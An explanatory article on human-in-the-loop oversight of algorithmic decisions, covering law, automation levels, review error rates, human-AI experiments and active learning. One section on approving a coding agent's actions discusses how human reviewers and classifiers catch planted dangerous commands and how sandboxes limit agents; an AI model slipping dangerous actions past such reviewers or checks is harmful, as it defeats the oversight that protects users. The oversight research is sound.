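# Human-in-the-loop arrangements for algorithmic decisions: where the human sits and what the law asks in different contexts

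## What a human in the loop is and why the law asks for one

A human in the loop is a person who must act before a decision made with the help of software can take effect. Banks, employers, welfare offices, police forces, courts, websites and hospitals all use software that scores people or cases, ranks them or recommends what to do. Often a person then approves the result, monitors it or reconsiders it on request. How much that person can change varies widely.

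Suppose a woman asks her bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank has bought a model that uses her income, debts and payment history to produce a score, which estimates how likely she is to repay. The bank is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a system to make decisions, as distinct from the company that built it. A clerk looks at the score and her payslips, then grants or refuses the loan. The clerk is in the loop because nothing happens until the clerk acts. This is a hybrid decision, meaning that both an algorithm's output and a person's judgement contribute to it. If the clerk lends despite a poor score, that departure from the system's output is an override.

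A human is on the loop when a system acts by default while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, a bank's software might grant or refuse loans and send the letters at six o'clock, while a clerk can see a list of the day's outcomes and hold any of them back. If the clerk is too busy to check the list, each applicant still gets a letter with the software's decision.

Or the bank may refuse her within a minute, without anyone reading her file. A clerk looks at the refusal only if she complains. This is after-the-fact review, in which a person reconsiders a decision that has already taken effect. The refusal itself was a solely automated decision, which in data protection law means a decision about a person made without meaningful human involvement.

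Human participation is "meaningful" when the person has the information, authority and time to change the outcome, as opposed to routinely approving it. A clerk who sees only the score, or who has to clear sixty files an hour, may approve every result, and the bank may then be making solely automated decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can have the same effect without any pressure from management. For example, a clerk might refuse a loan because the score is low, despite having a payslip that proves the model used an out-of-date income. Experts are prone to this bias as well as beginners, and training does not reliably correct it.

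Banks can also combine these arrangements. A model might decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a clerk, which is known as deferral.

In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count as "in the loop" anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, even if that person is ineffective or others would place them "on the loop". They chose this broad definition because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. Keeping the term for decisions that wait for a person, however, has the practical advantage that anyone can check whether a decision qualifies by seeing what happens when the person does nothing.

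In computer science, the phrase can also mean someone who helps to train a model, such as a worker who marks scanned payslips as genuine or forged so that the model can learn the difference. The worker's labels may affect the decision on every later loan application, but the worker makes none of those decisions, and an applicant who is refused cannot ask the worker to reconsider. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in an editorial also titled *Humans in the Loop*, define the term as the building of human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated systems "at strategic points". This definition is broad enough to cover both the worker who labels the payslips and a person who takes part in the decision itself. Legal rules on automated decisions are mostly about the latter.

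### Dividing the work between people and machines

The question of which tasks to leave to people is much older than lending software. The psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues addressed it in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report he edited for the board planning air navigation in the United States. They judged that people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

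Engineers came to call the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Read literally, it assigns each task to whichever side performs it better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend it as a simple theory that still predicts fairly well what gets automated. They concede that machines had by then overtaken people on parts of it; machine learning, for example, had given computers a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts himself came to regard the attempt at a list as "trivial and somewhat misleading". Later critics mainly object that automating part of a job changes the part that remains. Crootof and colleagues therefore warn that lawmakers fall into a "MABA-MABA trap" when they assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. It may just as easily combine human slowness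 with the machine's inflexibility.

Readers of the 1951 report have often overlooked its warning that people make poor monitors. Fitts and his colleagues wrote that people become inattentive and bored during long periods of inactivity, and sometimes fall asleep. They proposed having machines monitor people instead. They had some experimental support for this, but still listed it among the hypotheses that needed testing in real workplaces.

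*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, defined ten levels of automation. In the paraphrase presented at GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, the human does everything at level one. The computer offers options at level two and suggests one of them at level three. At level four it selects an action and the human chooses whether to carry it out. At the top of the scale, the computer acts alone. A bank clerk who works through the file with some help from a score is near the bottom. A clerk whose screen reads "refuse" above a button marked "confirm" is at about level four. Both are in the loop, so knowing that a human is in the loop tells us little about how much of the decision that person makes.

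*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong higher up the scale. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something fails. But skills fade without use, and a person who has not been controlling the process lacks a current picture of it. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Monitoring is also difficult, since even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve the problem,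 because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough, a human has no good way to tell which of the computer's decisions to accept. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. Her operators also had only seconds or minutes to respond, but that pressure does not carry over to a loan desk, where a file can wait for days. Her objection does carry over, at least for a clerk who has only the data that the model has already used. A clerk with a payslip that the model never saw can catch a mistake even if the model is the better forecaster.

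People debating autonomous weapons use the same terms. A commander who must approve each target is in the loop. A crew supervising a missile-defence battery that fires unless they stop it is on the loop. By 2016, over thirty states had defensive systems with such a mode, according to a count that Crootof and colleagues cite. If a weapon selects and attacks targets unsupervised, people are out of the loop, or "off" it. Campaigners want rules requiring human involvement in any decision to use lethal force.

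Whether a human is in the loop depends largely on which tasks the loop includes. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed defining autonomous weapons by two functions, selecting targets and attacking them. Crootof and colleagues object that this leaves out the people who build and train software that recommends targets, although its recommendations can also lead to deaths. They also give the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car up and down, the human operator disappeared long ago, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. In lending, a loop that covers only the final refusal leaves out whoever set the cut-off score.

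### The legal idea

European law has restricted fully automated decisions for almost fifty years. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to France's data protection law of January 6, 1978, which barred courts from basing decisions that assess human behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 data protection directive turned this into a general right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept the rule in Article 22, with explicit references to profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The word "solely" left an obvious loophole, because a bank could add a clerk at the end of the process and call the decision human. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close it in their 2017 guidelines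 by calling for meaningful involvement and "not a token review".

### Five reasons for wanting a person there

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for which a law might require a human, and five of them bear most directly on decisions about people.

The most obvious reason to involve a human is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds when no answer came, all without a person looking at the case. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent in cases a human had reviewed. This is evidence that a reviewer helps, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and human review still left many errors uncorrected.

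Software that is accurate for most people can also be wrong about a particular applicant. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, which makes the estimate useless for a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. A loan applicant whose income dipped during parental leave is in a similar position. But if clerks adjust every case, the bank loses the consistency that was much of the reason for buying the software.

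A person can also give reasons. The woman who was refused a loan needs to know why before she can decide whether to accept the refusal or fight it, and some models are too complex even for their designers to explain. But a clerk who does not understand the score either can only guess at the reasons afterwards. Crootof and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI had contributed to it, though where the data came from mattered far more to them. Human involvement may make a decision more acceptable even if the explanation is false.

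Somebody should also answer for the result. Holding a person responsible is fair when they had the power, information, judgement and time to decide otherwise. Without these, they become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for a system that others designed. The American road safety regulator found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge but without time to respond.

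Respect for the person affected is harder to define as a reason. The strong version of the argument is that judging someone by machine reduces them to their data, which is insulting even when the judgement is correct. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky rejects this as "neo-Luddite". A weaker version is that people deserve a chance to be heard, to explain their circumstances and to contest the outcome. This is easier to defend and to write into law, but most of its support comes from the other reasons for involving a human. If software could provide a real hearing, the weaker argument would no longer require a human.

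Each of these reasons requires something different of the human. A clerk who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, as Crootof and colleagues point out, while one who is there to explain needs insight into the model but no power over it. One who is there to absorb blame need only be present. So if a bank has clerks telephone rejected applicants to explain their scores but gives them no authority to change those scores, the calls don't correct any errors. A clerk who can stop the system may catch a batch of absurd refusals, but no one will have considered most applicants' circumstances. Review on complaint can give an individual a proper hearing and still leave most errors uncorrected, because it reaches only people who know that something has happened and have the energy to object. In Michigan, for example, many of the people accused never saw the questionnaire.

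The reasons for requiring a human can also conflict. If software came to predict reoffending better than judges do, which Crootof and colleagues consider an immense "if", keeping a judge in charge of sentencing might make the predictions worse. A legislature could still reasonably want a judge, because a defendant has a claim to a hearing and to be given reasons. That argument doesn't apply to shooting down an incoming missile, so the case for a human in a missile-defence battery has to rest on other grounds.

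## The design choices that decide what the human can do

A bank clerk's control depends on choices that managers and software suppliers make before the first application arrives, such as what the clerk's screen shows and what happens to a file that nobody opens.

### Eight choices

A clerk who checks a loan application before the model runs can correct a wrong income figure before it affects the score, but has no say in what the bank does with the score. A clerk who reviews the score before the bank sends its decision can change the result, but by then the model has reduced the file to a number. Once the letter has gone out, a clerk can still reverse a refusal, but the applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

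The bank also has to decide what happens if the clerk does nothing. A backlog delays decisions if files wait for the clerk, and lets unchecked decisions through if they don't. The bank could also treat any file still unopened after ten days as a refusal, but then applicants would be refused because the bank was slow. Defaults on the form matter too, because when the model's answer is already filled in, the easiest thing for the clerk to do is leave it.

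If there are too many files to read, someone has to choose which ones the clerk reviews. The clerk might get a random sample, all loans above a certain sum, every refusal, only complaints, or cases where the model's confidence is low. A clerk who sees only refusals can approve good applicants who were turned down but can't stop a bad loan. A random sample gives the bank a fair estimate of its error rate, but most applicants get no human review.

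The clerk may form a view before or after seeing the output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the difference with 150 people in Spain, who read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw ratings from a supposed AI system, which contradicted the testimony in the last case. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, against 37% of those who saw it first. In the other two cases the AI was right, and seeing its rating first helped. Among people who saw it first, 63% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it.

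Judging first had much less effect on the final decision. When people who had already given their own view saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change their answer, only 43% ended up with the right one. Among those who had not judged first, 34% did, and the gap could easily be chance. Few people accepted the error (25 of the 150). The largest group, 67 people, chose "medium". A bank that wants a clerk's independent view should therefore keep that first view on file, and perhaps send disagreements to a colleague, instead of letting the clerk revise it after seeing the score.

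The other information the clerk sees matters as much as the order. It helps to have evidence that the model lacked and to know how often the model is wrong. Officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, do not see its track record on screen. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, and officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time. Even trained people can make mistakes when a display is bad. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. A notice on the bridge showed which station was steering the ship, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control.

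Authority to override may exist on paper but be too burdensome or risky to use. For example, a loan clerk who departs from the score may have to write a justification, get a manager's signature and answer for the loan if it goes bad, while nobody asks about the refusals the clerk confirmed. Confirming is then the safer choice for the clerk, even when the clerk is fairly sure the score is wrong.

Caseload can have the same effect without any rule about overrides. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the system's typical weaknesses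 or concentrated on borderline grades.

Finally, the bank can choose whether to record overrides. Without a record of what the clerk changed, why, and how the loan turned out, nobody can tell whether the clerks improve the results. Even a good record is incomplete, because a bank never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. And if managers use the record to single out clerks with high override rates, clerks will soon override less often.

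### Counting the questions that matter

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these arrangements using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continue with the answer. At a bank, for example, the software is the program and the clerk is the oracle. Only "real" queries count, meaning those whose answers can change which results are still possible. A box that the clerk must tick but the software ignores is not a real query, and neither is an emergency stop, which ends the process without a result.

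This gives three kinds of set-up. Write *x* for the application, *T* for the software and *f* for the clerk's way of answering questions.

- In **trivial monitoring** there are no real queries. The software computes *T*(*x*) by itself, and the clerk can only let it run or halt it. Mathematicians call *T* a total function, because it assigns a result to every input.
- In **endpoint action** there is exactly one, at the end. The software turns the application into a question and the clerk's answer is the decision, so the result is *f*(*T*(*x*)). This is a many-one reduction.
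- In **involved interaction** there are several, with no limit fixed in advance, and each question can depend on earlier answers. This is a Turing reduction.

A route planner can take any of these forms. It might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, show several to choose from, or work with the driver from the start to decide where and when to travel. At the loan desk, involved interaction might mean that the software asks whether a dip in income was temporary, recalculates, and then asks about a guarantor.

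Arrangements that are mathematically equivalent can differ in practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, are equivalent to one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> options, so a formal analysis can treat them as endpoint action. But a clerk who can answer twenty questions cannot read a list of a million items. Chiodo and colleagues accept that people "do not operate like abstract oracles", and they list failures that can arise from the machine, the workflow, the interface between machine and person, the person, or outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws and workplace pressure.

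Chiodo and colleagues apply the list to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but had no category for a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and spent the next four seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about human reaction time. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes, and the driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone. The machine, the workflow, the interface and the person all failed, though only the driver was held legally responsible. They class the arrangement as trivial monitoring. That is a loose fit, since the driver had the controls to steer as well as brake, but not enough time to use them.

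A monitor who can only stop the process is especially prone to boredom, automation bias and a lack of nerve. Endpoint action depends on a single human judgement, so a confusing screen does more damage. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, because people can contribute their knowledge at many points and one large black box is broken into smaller ones. They concede that it brings fatigue and unclear roles, and that a person can seem influential through many small exchanges while changing little. It also makes responsibility harder to trace. The bank could rerun the software with one of the clerk's answers changed, but the later questions might then be different, and nobody knows how the clerk would have answered them. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

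### Necessary link or corrector

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. It compares the person in the loop to a gate that every decision has to pass through, and the person on the loop to a switch that can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. On one version of the ten-level automation scale, the computer carries out its suggestion at level five if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. The scale treats this difference as just another step, but Baum and Laux consider it a difference in kind, because if the human does nothing, the decision is blocked at level five and goes ahead at level six.

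They also distinguish correctors by when they can act. A synchronous corrector can intervene before a decision takes effect, even if only by reviewing the day's letters in a batch before they go out. An asynchronous one reads the logs later and can improve only future decisions. An anticipatory one sets limits in advance, for example by barring the software from refusing anyone over a missing document. A clerk who hears complaints doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the clerk reverses individual decisions after they take effect. The simplest solution is to treat the complaint as a new decision process in which the clerk is a necessary link.

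Whether a human is in the loop or on it depends on the process in question. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for rerouting. A driver who can adjust how sensitive the brakes are also has anticipatory control over emergency braking.

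A decision can require a person's approval without giving that person much influence over it. Baum and Laux would call a clerk who can only choose "send" or "hold" a gate, because no letter leaves without a click, while Chiodo and colleagues would call the same clerk a trivial monitor, because the click cannot change the letter's contents. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer" for someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce risks substantially, which they regard as a corrector's job. A clerk who must approve every file is part of the process and may lack the distance to criticise it, so they suggest adding reviewers elsewhere in the organisation who look at overall patterns.

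Design also affects whether a person can form a view without the system. A judge who reads a risk score alongside the case file could have reached the same view without the score, whereas a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display could not have done so without the display. Long use can make people more dependent on a system. A clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for years may come to judge danger by the system's criteria, even while overruling it, and is then a less independent check.

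### What the person is for

The right design also depends on the person's role. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person may fill several. The right-hand column below shows how each role applies to the loan desk.

| Role | Purpose | What it takes at a loan desk |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the result to the individual, counter bias | Evidence the model lacked and power to change the result |
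| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, in an emergency | A stop control and practice in deciding without the score |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Insight into how the score came about |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Time to hear the applicant |
| Accountability | Carry liability or blame | A named clerk, with real control if the blame is to be fair |
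| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or represent human values | Presence |
| Friction | Slow automated decisions down | Files that wait until the clerk acts |
| Warm body | Preserve human jobs | A post, whatever its tasks |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Contact with applicants |

Several of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy. A clerk who provides friction, for example, does the job by slowing the process down. In the corrective role, what the human needs depends on the type of error. A clerk can catch an error in a single file by checking a payslip, but is unlikely to notice from reading one file at a time that the model underrates applicants from a particular district. Someone has to compare results across many files to find that pattern.

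### When review reduces errors

A reviewer in the corrective role reduces errors only by correcting more wrong decisions than they introduce. Suppose the bank's software decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. A clerk reviews all of them, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 correct results. That leaves 60 of the original errors and adds 45 new ones, for a total of 105, five more than without the clerk.

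More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is lower than *e* only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently *c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1 = 9, while the clerk's ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8. To meet the condition, the clerk would have to catch more than 45% of the errors or wrongly overturn fewer than about 4.4% of the correct results. Equivalently, more than half of all overrides must be right, but only 40 of this clerk's 85 are.

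The more accurate the software, the harder it is for the clerk to improve on it. If the software were wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000, the same clerk would fix 80 errors and create 40, a clear improvement. If it were wrong in only ten, the clerk would fix four and create about fifty. A clerk with these abilities helps only when the software is wrong in more than one case in nine. The clerk may also catch a smaller share of errors as they become rare, because people pay less attention when there is little to find.

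The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. If an error that the clerk corrects would have done harm *A*, and an error that the clerk introduces does harm *B*, the condition becomes *ecA* > (1 − *e*)*fB*. A clerk who stops catastrophic mistakes but introduces a few minor ones may be worth having even if the total number of errors rises. This is a good argument for review in some settings, but anyone who makes it should be able to say which mistakes the reviewer prevents.

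### What happened when researchers added a person

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an online experiment with 292 people, over half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants predicted how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test, on a scale of 100, using nine facts about each pupil. They chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, which the researchers had matched for accuracy. One group had to submit each recommendation unchanged, while the other could first adjust the number, which was already filled in on the form. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

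The unchanged predictions missed the true rank by 17.4 points on average, and those that people could adjust missed by 18.0, a small but statistically significant loss of accuracy. People adjusted 63% of the recommendations, so rubber-stamping did not cause the loss. But they changed the worst recommendations slightly less often than the others (60% compared with 64%), and by smaller amounts. This fits Bainbridge's objection, since participants had only the nine facts that the model had used. The experiment did not test reviewers who had evidence of their own.

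People liked being able to adjust the model's predictions. This option raised the share who chose the model over another person from 66% to 73%, and it made people more confident in predictions that were slightly less accurate. When asked how often a human should monitor important algorithmic decisions, they answered 75 on average, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Sele and Chugunova note that people may be unaware of the loss of accuracy or may think oversight is worth it.

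*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, so 0.5 means half a standard deviation. The combinations did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). If the law forbids the bank to automate the decision, the right baseline is the clerk alone, but if the bank would otherwise let the software decide, it has to ask whether adding the clerk improves on the software.

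The combination's performance depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI identified birds correctly in 73% of images and people in 81%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were only 55% accurate, and the combination reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the software.

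Results varied widely around this average. Decision tasks showed a loss (*g* = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something showed a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, notes that the overall loss also disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and software separate parts of the task, so the pooled result mostly reflects one design, in which the software gives a complete answer and a person then reconsiders it.

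The pattern is the same with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and code 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the job, which is consistent with the earlier work. However, this is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

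### Screens, feedback and boredom

Designers often show reviewers why the model reached its answer, to help them judge it. In the 2024 meta-analysis, these explanations made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found a possible reason. Only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without that feedback, the human and model together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people received both, the pair tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.3), although the range of plausible values included zero. Explanations may therefore be of little use to reviewers who never learn the correct answers.

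None of those experiments deliberately varied feedback, so Berger and colleagues cannot show that it caused the improvement. But feedback plausibly helps, which gives a bank another reason to record overrides and show loan officers how the loans turned out. Loan officers would have to wait months or years for that information, whereas laboratory participants get it at once.

Reviewers also have to want to do the work. Participants in the 2025 grading workshops said they needed a clear role, some insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with colleagues and the AI. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, then followed a real case for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant and commented on the assistant's behaviour.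 Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week. In Baum and Laux's terms, the tutors were asynchronous correctors, because the students had already read the answers.

The tutors found the time and effort manageable but the work repetitive, and they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. One asked whether anyone would use the reviews. After two months the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had said. Filtering made the task more varied and sharing created some sense of community, but the tutors still could not tell whether their comments had any effect. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for a missing link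 between what overseers do and how the system behaves. With eight tutors on one course, the study cannot show how common the problem is, though many reviewers of AI conversations are likely to recognise it. The study also did not measure whether the tutors caught more errors.

### Approving what an AI agent does

A loan application ends in one decision, but an AI agent, a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, may run hundreds of commands before it finishes. Any of them could delete a file or send data to the wrong place. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally kept its user in the loop by asking for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

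Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most of the commands are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. The software company Hyrax reports a better test, which used planted dangerous commands. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered fifty or more requests. A full comparison would also require knowing how many harmless commands each stopped, since the condition for useful review depends on both rates.

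In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default reviewer on several of its subscription plans. The company has a commercial interest in letting its agent run longer. It reports that business customers who use the automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes, but those customers chose the mode, so they may have been more productive anyway.

Longer tasks require more approvals and also make each one harder to judge. Each action depends on earlier ones, so a user who approves a mistaken step early on may later approve sensible-looking steps that build on it. Commands that are harmless one by one can also cause harm in combination, and a request to approve a single command does not show where the sequence is heading. Users seem to engage more with whole plans. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts, compared with 3% of individual requests.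 A plan is short enough to read and leaves real alternatives open, although approving it does not guarantee that the agent will keep to it.

The remaining option is to set limits before the agent starts, such as which folders it may change and whether it may use the internet. Baum and Laux think such anticipatory control may still work where an agent acts too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to react. Anthropic describes its sandbox, a closed environment that prevents dangerous actions, as safe but laborious, because the user has to configure it for each new capability.

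A user can hold several of these positions in one session, as a necessary link who approves the plan, a corrector who can interrupt the run, and the author of its limits. In automatic mode, the agent goes back to asking the user to approve individual actions if the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. By then the user has avoided most of the routine requests, and the commands that follow are more likely to deserve a careful look.

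## Human-in-the-loop machine learning: people who help train the model

People who help train a model, such as workers who mark payslips as genuine or forged, influence its decisions long before it produces any for a person to approve. Human-in-the-loop machine learning is the field that studies their role. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning*, describe its aim as training an accurate model at the lowest cost, and add that human knowledge also helps promote automation. By that standard, a project does well if it ends up needing less human work.

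### How the surveys divide the field

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods by who controls the learning. In active learning, the software stays in control and selects the cases that people label. In interactive machine learning, users work more closely with the model, seeing what it does and adjusting it as they go. In machine teaching, an expert in the subject decides what the model learns from.

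Wu and colleagues instead sort by stage, separating work on the data, intervention in training, and the design of systems around the model. In one example of intervention in training, a rumour detector sends its verdicts to journalists, and its developers use the journalists' corrections to retrain it. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) also goes through the model's lifecycle step by step.

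In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) focus on the type of feedback people give. They use the example of a warehouse robot learning where to put new stock. A worker can show it what to do, categorise its attempts as good or bad, or rank several proposed shelves by preference. The worker can also evaluate a movement in detail, for example by correcting the robot's grip before it drops a box.

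Cui and colleagues would call the worker's marking of payslips categorising, and Wu and colleagues would call it working on the data. It is active learning only if the software picked the payslips. To find out who is responsible for a model's mistakes, it is most useful to ask who had control, because that person or program chose what the model learned from.

Engineers care more about the type of feedback, because it limits how much one answer can teach. A yes-or-no rating carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. Ranking four shelves has 4! = 24 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. But ranking takes longer, and a worker who has to choose between two equally bad grips has no way to describe a good one. Cui and colleagues point out that the field has no common measure of the burden on the teacher. Measuring time doesn't capture mental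 effort, and people's own ratings of their effort vary widely.

### Active learning

A company with a million scanned payslips cannot afford to have people label them all. Active learning tries to spend a limited budget on the payslips that will teach the model most. The loop, as Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) set it out in *From Selection to Generation*, has five steps:

1. Train a first model on a small set of labelled cases.
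2. Use the model to pick the most informative cases from the unlabelled pool.
3. Have a person label them, and move them into the labelled set.
4. Train the model again on the larger set.
5. Repeat from step two until the budget runs out or the model stops improving.

The most common way to pick cases is uncertainty sampling, which selects those the model finds hardest to predict. Entropy is one measure of this uncertainty. If the model gives each possible label *c* a probability *p<sub>c</sub>*, the entropy in bits is

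*H* = −Σ *p<sub>c</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>c</sub>*.

With only two labels, and a probability *p* that the payslip is forged, this becomes

*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

| Predicted probability of forgery | Entropy | Order of labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.00 bits | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 bits | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 3 |

The worker sees the payslip at 0.52 first, because the model's prediction there is barely better than a coin toss. At 0.95, the worker's answer will probably just confirm the prediction. A payslip at 0.05 would also have an entropy of 0.29 bits, because the model would give it a 0.95 probability of being genuine.

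Two other measures are least confidence, which picks the case whose likeliest label has the lowest probability, and margin sampling, which picks the case with the smallest gap between the two likeliest labels. Both give the same ranking as entropy when there are two labels, but may not when there are three. Suppose the labels are "genuine", "forged" and "illegible", and the model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 to one payslip and 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 to another. Margin sampling picks the first because its top two labels are nearly tied. Least confidence picks the second, as does entropy (1.54 bits against 1.07).

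All these measures can waste labels. If one employer's payslips have an unusual layout, they may fill a whole batch, even though labelling the tenth adds little after the first. The model may also be uncertain about a payslip because it is too blurred for anyone to read, and then the worker can only guess. It is harder to notice when a model is wrong with high confidence, as it may be about a type of forgery missing from its training data, because the software never sends those payslips to anyone. Uncertainty scores also mean little at the start, when the model has been trained on few labels or none. Engineers call this the cold-start problem.

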